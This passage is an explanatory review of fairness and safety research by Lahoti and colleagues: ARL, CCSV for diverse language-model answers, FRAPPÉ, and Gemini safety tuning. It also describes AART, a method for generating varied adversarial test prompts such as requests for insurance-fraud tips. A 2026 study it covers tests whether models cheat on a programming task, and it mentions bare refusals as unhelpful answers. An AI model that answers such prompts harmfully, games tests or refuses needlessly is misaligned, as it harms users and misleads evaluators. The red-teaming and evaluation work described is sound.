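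On LSAC, the model's 0.94 accuracy for race would be no better than always guessing "white" if 94% of the students were white. Its 0.58 for sex is at most eight points better than always guessing the more common sex, which scores at least 0.50. The model clearly beat guessing only for sex on Adult, where it scored 0.84 and always guessing "male" would score 0.67. AUC would have been a better test, and Lahoti and colleagues chose it for their main results because a trivial prediction can score well on accuracy.

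ARL's adversary can help a group without working out anyone's race, if it finds a pattern in the errors that many of the group's members fit. That still leaves the COMPAS result without a good explanation. One NeurIPS reviewer called the result "not only surprising but also concerning", because prior records and arrests are known to be racially biased, and one would expect them to reveal race. NeurIPS accepted the paper but described a clear explanation as "of critical importance" in its meta-review.

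In the published paper, Lahoti and her coauthors conjecture that the signals of race in COMPAS may be too weak and the labels too noisy. Results in the supplement suggest that weak signals are not the only problem. Even when the adversary received race and sex directly, along with the label, the worst-served group's AUC was only 0.681, compared with 0.674 for ordinary training.

### Wrong labels and missing checks

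To test the effect of wrong labels, Lahoti and colleagues randomly flipped a growing share of the income labels in the Adult dataset and measured AUC for women on clean test data. Both ARL and DRO are sensitive to such errors because neither can distinguish a wrong prediction from a wrong label. They performed almost equally until about 20% of the labels were wrong, after which DRO deteriorated sharply. The researchers had also set DRO's minimum group size to 20%. ARL also performed better than DRO and ordinary training when they varied the share of women in the training data.

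Random label errors are easier for ARL to handle than systematic ones, which the experiment does not test. If police arrest people in one neighbourhood more often for the same behaviour, the wrong labels in COMPAS follow a pattern that an adversary can find. ARL would then push the learner to reproduce the bias more faithfully.

A bank would also struggle to find out whether ARL had worked, because computing AUC by race requires knowing people's race. Lahoti and colleagues name this as a limitation of all such methods. The exception for compliance testing in US lending rules might help in some cases. Without data on race, the bank can check whether overall AUC has fallen, but not whether any racial group is better off.

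### Replication and later comparisons

In the undated code repository *Reproducibility Project*, TomFrederik rebuilt ARL in different software and extended it to images of handwritten characters. The project's front page gives its aims but no results, and no published replication report has been found.

The NeurIPS reviewer who found the COMPAS result concerning also asked for a theoretical guarantee of when ARL works, which the paper lacks. Later work has left the question open. The 2025 survey *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* includes ARL among the methods for max-min fairness when group labels are completely missing. It also cites Chakrabarti's argument that ARL may fail to track every subgroup, because patterns of unfairness vary between datasets and phases of training.

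Researchers still compare new methods with ARL. In *Unbiased Model Prediction Without Using Protected Attribute Information*, Majumdar, Mittal and colleagues (2026) tested it on LFWA, a set of 13,233 face photographs, where the task is to recognise features such as black hair or a big nose. Their own method also works without knowing anyone's sex or age. It finds other features on which a model's accuracy is uneven, then trains the model to tell apart every combination of those features and the one it has to predict.

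Averaged over all the features, ARL was right 80.33% of the time and the new method 84.50%. The accuracy gap between men and women fell from 9.4 percentage points with ARL to 7.4 with the new method, and the gap between young and old people fell from 6.7 points to 5.0.

The setup of the comparison somewhat favours the newer method. Majumdar and colleagues retrained part of the image-recognition network for their own method, but gave ARL features from networks already trained in the ordinary way. They also scored fairness by the gaps between groups, although ARL's goal, max-min fairness, permits such gaps. ARL's lower overall accuracy is harder to excuse, because Lahoti and colleagues had presented better overall performance as one of its advantages.

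## From demographic representation to safety in language models

A bank's classifier can treat a group unfairly by refusing too many of its members, and a language model can do so by never mentioning them. In *Improving Diversity of Demographic Representation in Large Language Models*, Lahoti, Blumm and colleagues (2023) asked Flan-PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, to recommend a few CEOs to follow. It named Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Steve Jobs, all white men, although the question didn't call for that.

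Demographic representation means which kinds of people appear in a model's answers. The researchers knew of no earlier attempt to improve it in open-ended text. Search engines have a similar problem and can address it by reordering a list of candidate results, but a language model writes a single answer, so the answer itself has to change.

### How CCSV works

Collective-critiques and self-voting (CCSV) makes the model revise its own answer in four steps:

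1. The model answers the question as usual.
2. An instruction tells it to identify ways in which the answer lacks diversity and to suggest an improvement. It does this five times, and the critiques differ because text generation involves chance.
3. The model receives all the critiques as a list and rewrites its answer, again five times.
4. The model sees all five drafts and votes for the one that is most diverse and best answers the question. The user gets the draft with the most votes.

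In one test, the model had to name inspiring CEOs and began with Mark Zuckerberg and Bill Gates. One critique was that both were white men, another was that the list should include CEOs from Asia, Africa, Europe and South America, and a third was that it should be longer. The winning draft had ten names, including Mary Barra, Ginni Rometty, Satya Nadella and Sundar Pichai. The model acted on only some of the criticism, since eight of the ten were still men and all ten had run American companies.

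CCSV builds on a method that Anthropic introduced in *Constitutional AI* (2022) to make a model less harmful. In that method, the model criticises its answer to a harmful request against a written principle and rewrites the answer, and the developers train the model on these revisions. Later the model compares pairs of answers against the principles, and the developers use its choices in further training. CCSV runs each time someone asks a question, without training, written principles or examples. It also pools several critiques and drafts, whereas Constitutional AI uses one critique and one revision at a time.

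### Measuring diversity

Lahoti and colleagues wrote ten question templates and filled them with 105 professions, from archaeologists to YouTubers. Software then looked up the people in each answer in a knowledge graph, a database of facts about people and things, to find their ethnicity and gender (male, female or other). If pₐ is the share of people in category a, the two measures of diversity for one answer are

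entropy = −Σₐ pₐ log₂ pₐ

max-gap = maxₐ pₐ − minₐ pₐ

Risk Advisor uses entropy to measure uncertainty. Here, entropy reflects how hard it is to guess the gender of someone picked at random from the list. For three men and one woman, it is −0.75 log₂ 0.75 − 0.25 log₂ 0.25, or 0.81 bits. The max-gap is 0.75, the difference between the largest share (0.75 for men) and the smallest (0 for "other"). A list of only men has an entropy of 0 and a max-gap of 1.

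The researchers say that defining an ideal diverse answer is beyond the scope of their paper, but both of their measures imply one by giving the best score to equal shares. For gender, that means a third men, a third women and a third "other", regardless of the profession's actual makeup.

Some answers named nobody. A model asked whether it could name a few CEOs might just reply "Yes". The researchers gave such answers the worst scores, an entropy of 0 and a max-gap of 1. This affects the results a lot, since only 26% of Flan-PaLM's ordinary answers named anyone. The last column of the table, which is not from the paper, divides ethnicity entropy by the share of answers that named someone to give the average for those answers alone.

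| Method | Gender entropy | Ethnicity entropy | Answers naming anyone | Ethnicity entropy of those answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompting | 0.02 | 0.04 | 26% | 0.15 |
| Instruction to be diverse | 0.03 | 0.10 | 24% | 0.42 |
| Five examples of diverse answers | 0.25 | 0.77 | 80% | 0.96 |
| Constitutional AI, adapted, with five examples | 0.23 | 0.38 | 56% | 0.68 |
| CCSV | 0.33 | 0.76 | 93% | 0.82 |
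| CCSV with five examples | 0.49 | 1.08 | 96% | 1.13 |

CCSV raised ethnicity entropy from 0.04 to 0.76 and gender entropy from 0.02 to 0.33. The paper's text swaps the two gains, but its table is clear. Part of the increase came from getting the model to name people more often. Among answers that named someone, ethnicity entropy still rose from about 0.15 to 0.82, but showing the model five diverse lists produced 0.96. The paper claims that CCSV without examples beats every method with five examples. This is wrong for ethnicity, whether or not answers that name no one are counted. It is true for gender when those answers are counted.

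List length also affects these figures. A list with one name has an entropy of 0, and the five examples each contained 15 to 24 names.

The comparison with Constitutional AI is somewhat unfair, because in the adapted version the model had to look for eight faults at once, including racism, toxicity and illegality, while in CCSV it considered only diversity. In a better test, the researchers kept the examples from the adapted version and added pooling and voting, which raised ethnicity entropy from 0.38 to 1.08. When they tested the steps separately, pooling the critiques produced most of the gain and voting added a little more.

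### Human ratings and the limits of the method

Thirty raters in Latin America, Southeast Asia and Central Europe compared each method's answers with the ordinary ones. They found CCSV's answers more diverse in 89.5% of ratings and more helpful in 91.8%. The ordinary answers were easy to improve on, since most named nobody, but prompting with five examples did so less often, in 68% of ratings for diversity and 73% for helpfulness.

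CCSV had a clearer advantage on questions about culture, such as favourite cities or cuisines. The researchers reused all their prompts unchanged, so the five examples were still lists of people, such as singers and scientists. Raters found CCSV's answers more diverse than the ordinary ones in 57% of cases, against 21% for answers prompted with the five examples. With those examples added, CCSV reached 91%. Asking for criticism seems to carry over to a new subject much better than giving example answers does.

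A method like this could also diversify where it shouldn't, for example by including men when a user asks for female musicians. In a test with such requests, both versions of CCSV named mostly women while varying their ethnicity more than the other methods did. Prompting with five examples broke the user's condition most often. The test covers only conditions that the user states, not questions where the facts limit the answer, such as who has led a particular company.

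CCSV takes a lot of computation because the model writes at least eleven texts before it votes. Lahoti and colleagues suggest using it to produce training data instead, so that a model could learn to give a diverse answer directly. They tested only one family of models, in English, and think smaller models may be worse at criticising their own answers. They also warn that knowledge graphs can be out of date or cover some groups badly, and that technical fixes need to go together with changes in society.

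### Later work on diverse answers

In *Multilingual Prompting for Improving LLM Generation Diversity*, Wang, Pan and colleagues (2025) put the earlier paper's questions about professions to four newer models. They measured diversity as entropy, averaged over nationality, ethnicity and region, on a scale from 0 to 1. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 0.315 with ordinary prompts, 0.370 when asked to be as diverse as possible, and 0.415 when they asked in English, Chinese and Japanese and combined the answers.

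They also found that a list can score well on diversity because the model has made up some of the people, a problem that entropy can't detect. People searched online for 105 Chinese names that models had produced when prompted in English to answer as a Chinese speaker. Only 77 belonged to someone in the right profession, compared with 92 of 105 when the prompt was in Chinese.

Other researchers measure diversity against the real workforce instead of equal shares. *Generating the Modal Worker* (2025) compared workers generated by four models in 41 occupations with US labour statistics. In all four models, gender varied less than in reality for nearly every occupation, and in three of them race varied much less. By this standard, a mostly female list of nurses can be accurate, though it would score lower than a balanced list on Lahoti and colleagues' measures.

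In *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin*, Dhingra (2026) cites the CCSV paper as evidence that models erase minority groups when a question doesn't specify identity. She also argues that making a model safer can harm demographic representation, because safety training rewards consistent behaviour while fair representation requires variety. Lahoti worked on both representation and safety, and her next paper used variety to test for safety.

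### AART: varied questions for safety tests

A red team testing the bank's chatbot might ask a hundred questions about forged payslips and none about tax evasion. In *AART*, Radharapu, Robinson and colleagues (2023) make such gaps less likely by planning the variety of questions in advance.

Developers first choose how the questions should vary, for example by type of harm, kind of text and region. A language model lists examples of each, expanding "dangerous activities" into credit card fraud, animal cruelty and so on. The developers delete irrelevant items and decide how many questions they want on each of the rest. The model then combines items from different lists into questions, such as a request for tips for a YouTube video about insurance fraud in Chicago. Each question keeps labels for the items used to write it, so the developers can check coverage without reading every question.

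For an imaginary writing app with users around the world, AART produced 3,269 questions. Keyword searches found a dangerous activity in 38% of them, a kind of text in 15% and a region in 41%. For questions from an earlier automated method, adapted to the same app, the shares were 21%, 1% and 0%. For almost 39,000 questions that people had written for Anthropic, they were 3%, 1% and 2%.

Those people were testing a different system, so their low figures mainly show that a company can't rely on old test questions for a new product. The comparison with the automated method is more informative, although the keywords favour AART because they come from the categories it was designed to cover. Radharapu and colleagues also judged 92.5% of a sample of 120 questions to be good enough for testing. Neither check measures how often the questions would make a model misbehave.

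The variety was also uneven. Five places, including Africa and Micronesia, accounted for 53% of all mentions of regions, and cockfighting was among the five most common dangerous activities. The researchers had skipped a step they consider critical in real use, in which developers edit the lists.

### Fairness research continues

Lahoti kept publishing on group fairness after she started working on chatbots. FRAPPÉ, the method that Țifrea and colleagues introduced in December 2023, is for companies that can't retrain an unfair model. Like Risk Advisor, it leaves the original model alone and adds a second one:

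f_fair(x) = f_base(x) + T(x)

Here f_base(x) is the original model's score for person x, and T(x) is a learned correction. Training penalises T for moving scores away from the originals and for leaving a gap between groups, and a constant sets the balance between the two penalties. Earlier corrections of this kind required each new person's protected attribute. FRAPPÉ requires protected attributes only in training, so the bank could correct its scores without asking applicants about race.

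For a family of simple models, Țifrea and colleagues prove that this training has the same optimum as retraining the whole model with a fairness penalty. In experiments with other models, FRAPPÉ achieved about the same trade-offs between fairness and accuracy as retraining, and it did better when few training records included the protected attribute.

A study of language models as classifiers then included FRAPPÉ among its remedies. In *Inducing Group Fairness in Prompt-Based Language Model Decisions* (2024), a later version of their paper, Atwood, Lahoti and colleagues asked Google's PaLM 2 whether online comments were toxic. The false-positive rate, the share of harmless comments that the model flagged, was 89% higher for comments about Muslims than for comments about Christians, and 48% higher for comments about Jews.

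The researchers tried asking the model to be as fair as possible, in one version naming the group concerned. This either left the gap large or made the classifier less accurate, and both rates remained about 40% above the rate for Christians. One difficulty is that the model judges one comment at a time, while a gap in error rates only exists across many comments. FRAPPÉ reduced the gap without a severe loss of accuracy. Where the researchers could train a classifier on the model's internal activity, MinDiff, which had competed with ARL, generally did better than FRAPPÉ.

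Prompts may have more potential than these results suggest. In *When to Invoke*, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2026) use two indicators to detect when a model's toxicity judgements are likely to differ between groups, and apply extra prompts in those cases. They report smaller gaps between groups and stable predictions, without retraining.

Classifiers that filter harmful text can miss kinds of abuse that were absent from their training data. In *Automated Adversarial Discovery for Safety Classifiers*, Lal, Lahoti and colleagues (2024) look for ways to find these gaps automatically.

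No paper by Lahoti from 2025 or 2026 has been found. Google Research's page on Lahoti listed none in June 2026, but the page is incomplete and leaves out the CCSV paper.

### Safety tuning in Gemini

To make Gemini safer, its developers applied their general training method to harmful questions. They worked as a team, and Google's technical report, *Gemini*, does not credit anyone with individual steps.

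The team listed about 20 types of harm, including hate speech and unfounded medical advice, and collected questions likely to provoke them. Policy experts and engineers wrote some of the questions, based on failures they had seen. Language models generated others from policy instructions and keywords, much as in AART, and automated red-teaming found more.

The team then needed good answers to train on. People wrote some of them, and others came from a procedure "loosely inspired" by Constitutional AI, in which a language model used versions of Google's content policies to revise answers and choose among several candidates. For questions about elections, for example, the policy was not to take sides. Choosing among candidates resembles the vote in CCSV, but this part of the report cites only Constitutional AI as the procedure's inspiration, so the resemblance doesn't show that Google used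 CCSV in Gemini.

Developers call training on such answers supervised fine-tuning. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the reward model guides the training. For this stage, the team also collected ratings of answers to harmful questions.

The team had to avoid answers that were safe but useless, such as a bare refusal. In the report's example, a user asks for a credible-looking web page claiming that the Earth is flat, and an earlier version of Bard writes it. Gemini declined, but suggested scientific sources and explained how to label the page if it was meant as satire. The team also found that safety training on text did not carry over to questions that included images, so it created separate examples for those. It consulted local experts because hate speech targets different groups in different countries, such as the United States and Japan.

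According to the report, content policy violations fell over time, but medical advice and harassment still needed the most work. The report doesn't measure how much each stage of training contributed to the decline.

Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team investigated this in 2026 with two later models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. In *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, the team took versions that had only been through pretraining (the initial training on large amounts of data), gave them supervised fine-tuning but no reinforcement learning, and compared them with the released models. The tests covered harmful requests, harmless requests that look harmful, ethical dilemmas and opportunities to cheat on a programming task. The team also ran both versions on 50,000 real user prompts.

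The researchers were surprised by how similar the results were. They concluded that most of Gemini's safety-relevant behaviour comes from pretraining and supervised fine-tuning together, and they plan to focus more on fine-tuning. They caution that this may not apply to other companies' models or to future versions of Gemini.

The experiment doesn't separate the effect of fine-tuning from that of pretraining, or the effect of the safety examples from that of the rest of the fine-tuning data. It is also weak evidence of how well the 2023 procedure worked, since the models are much newer. But it suggests that the examples developers choose for fine-tuning matter more for safety than the team had expected.
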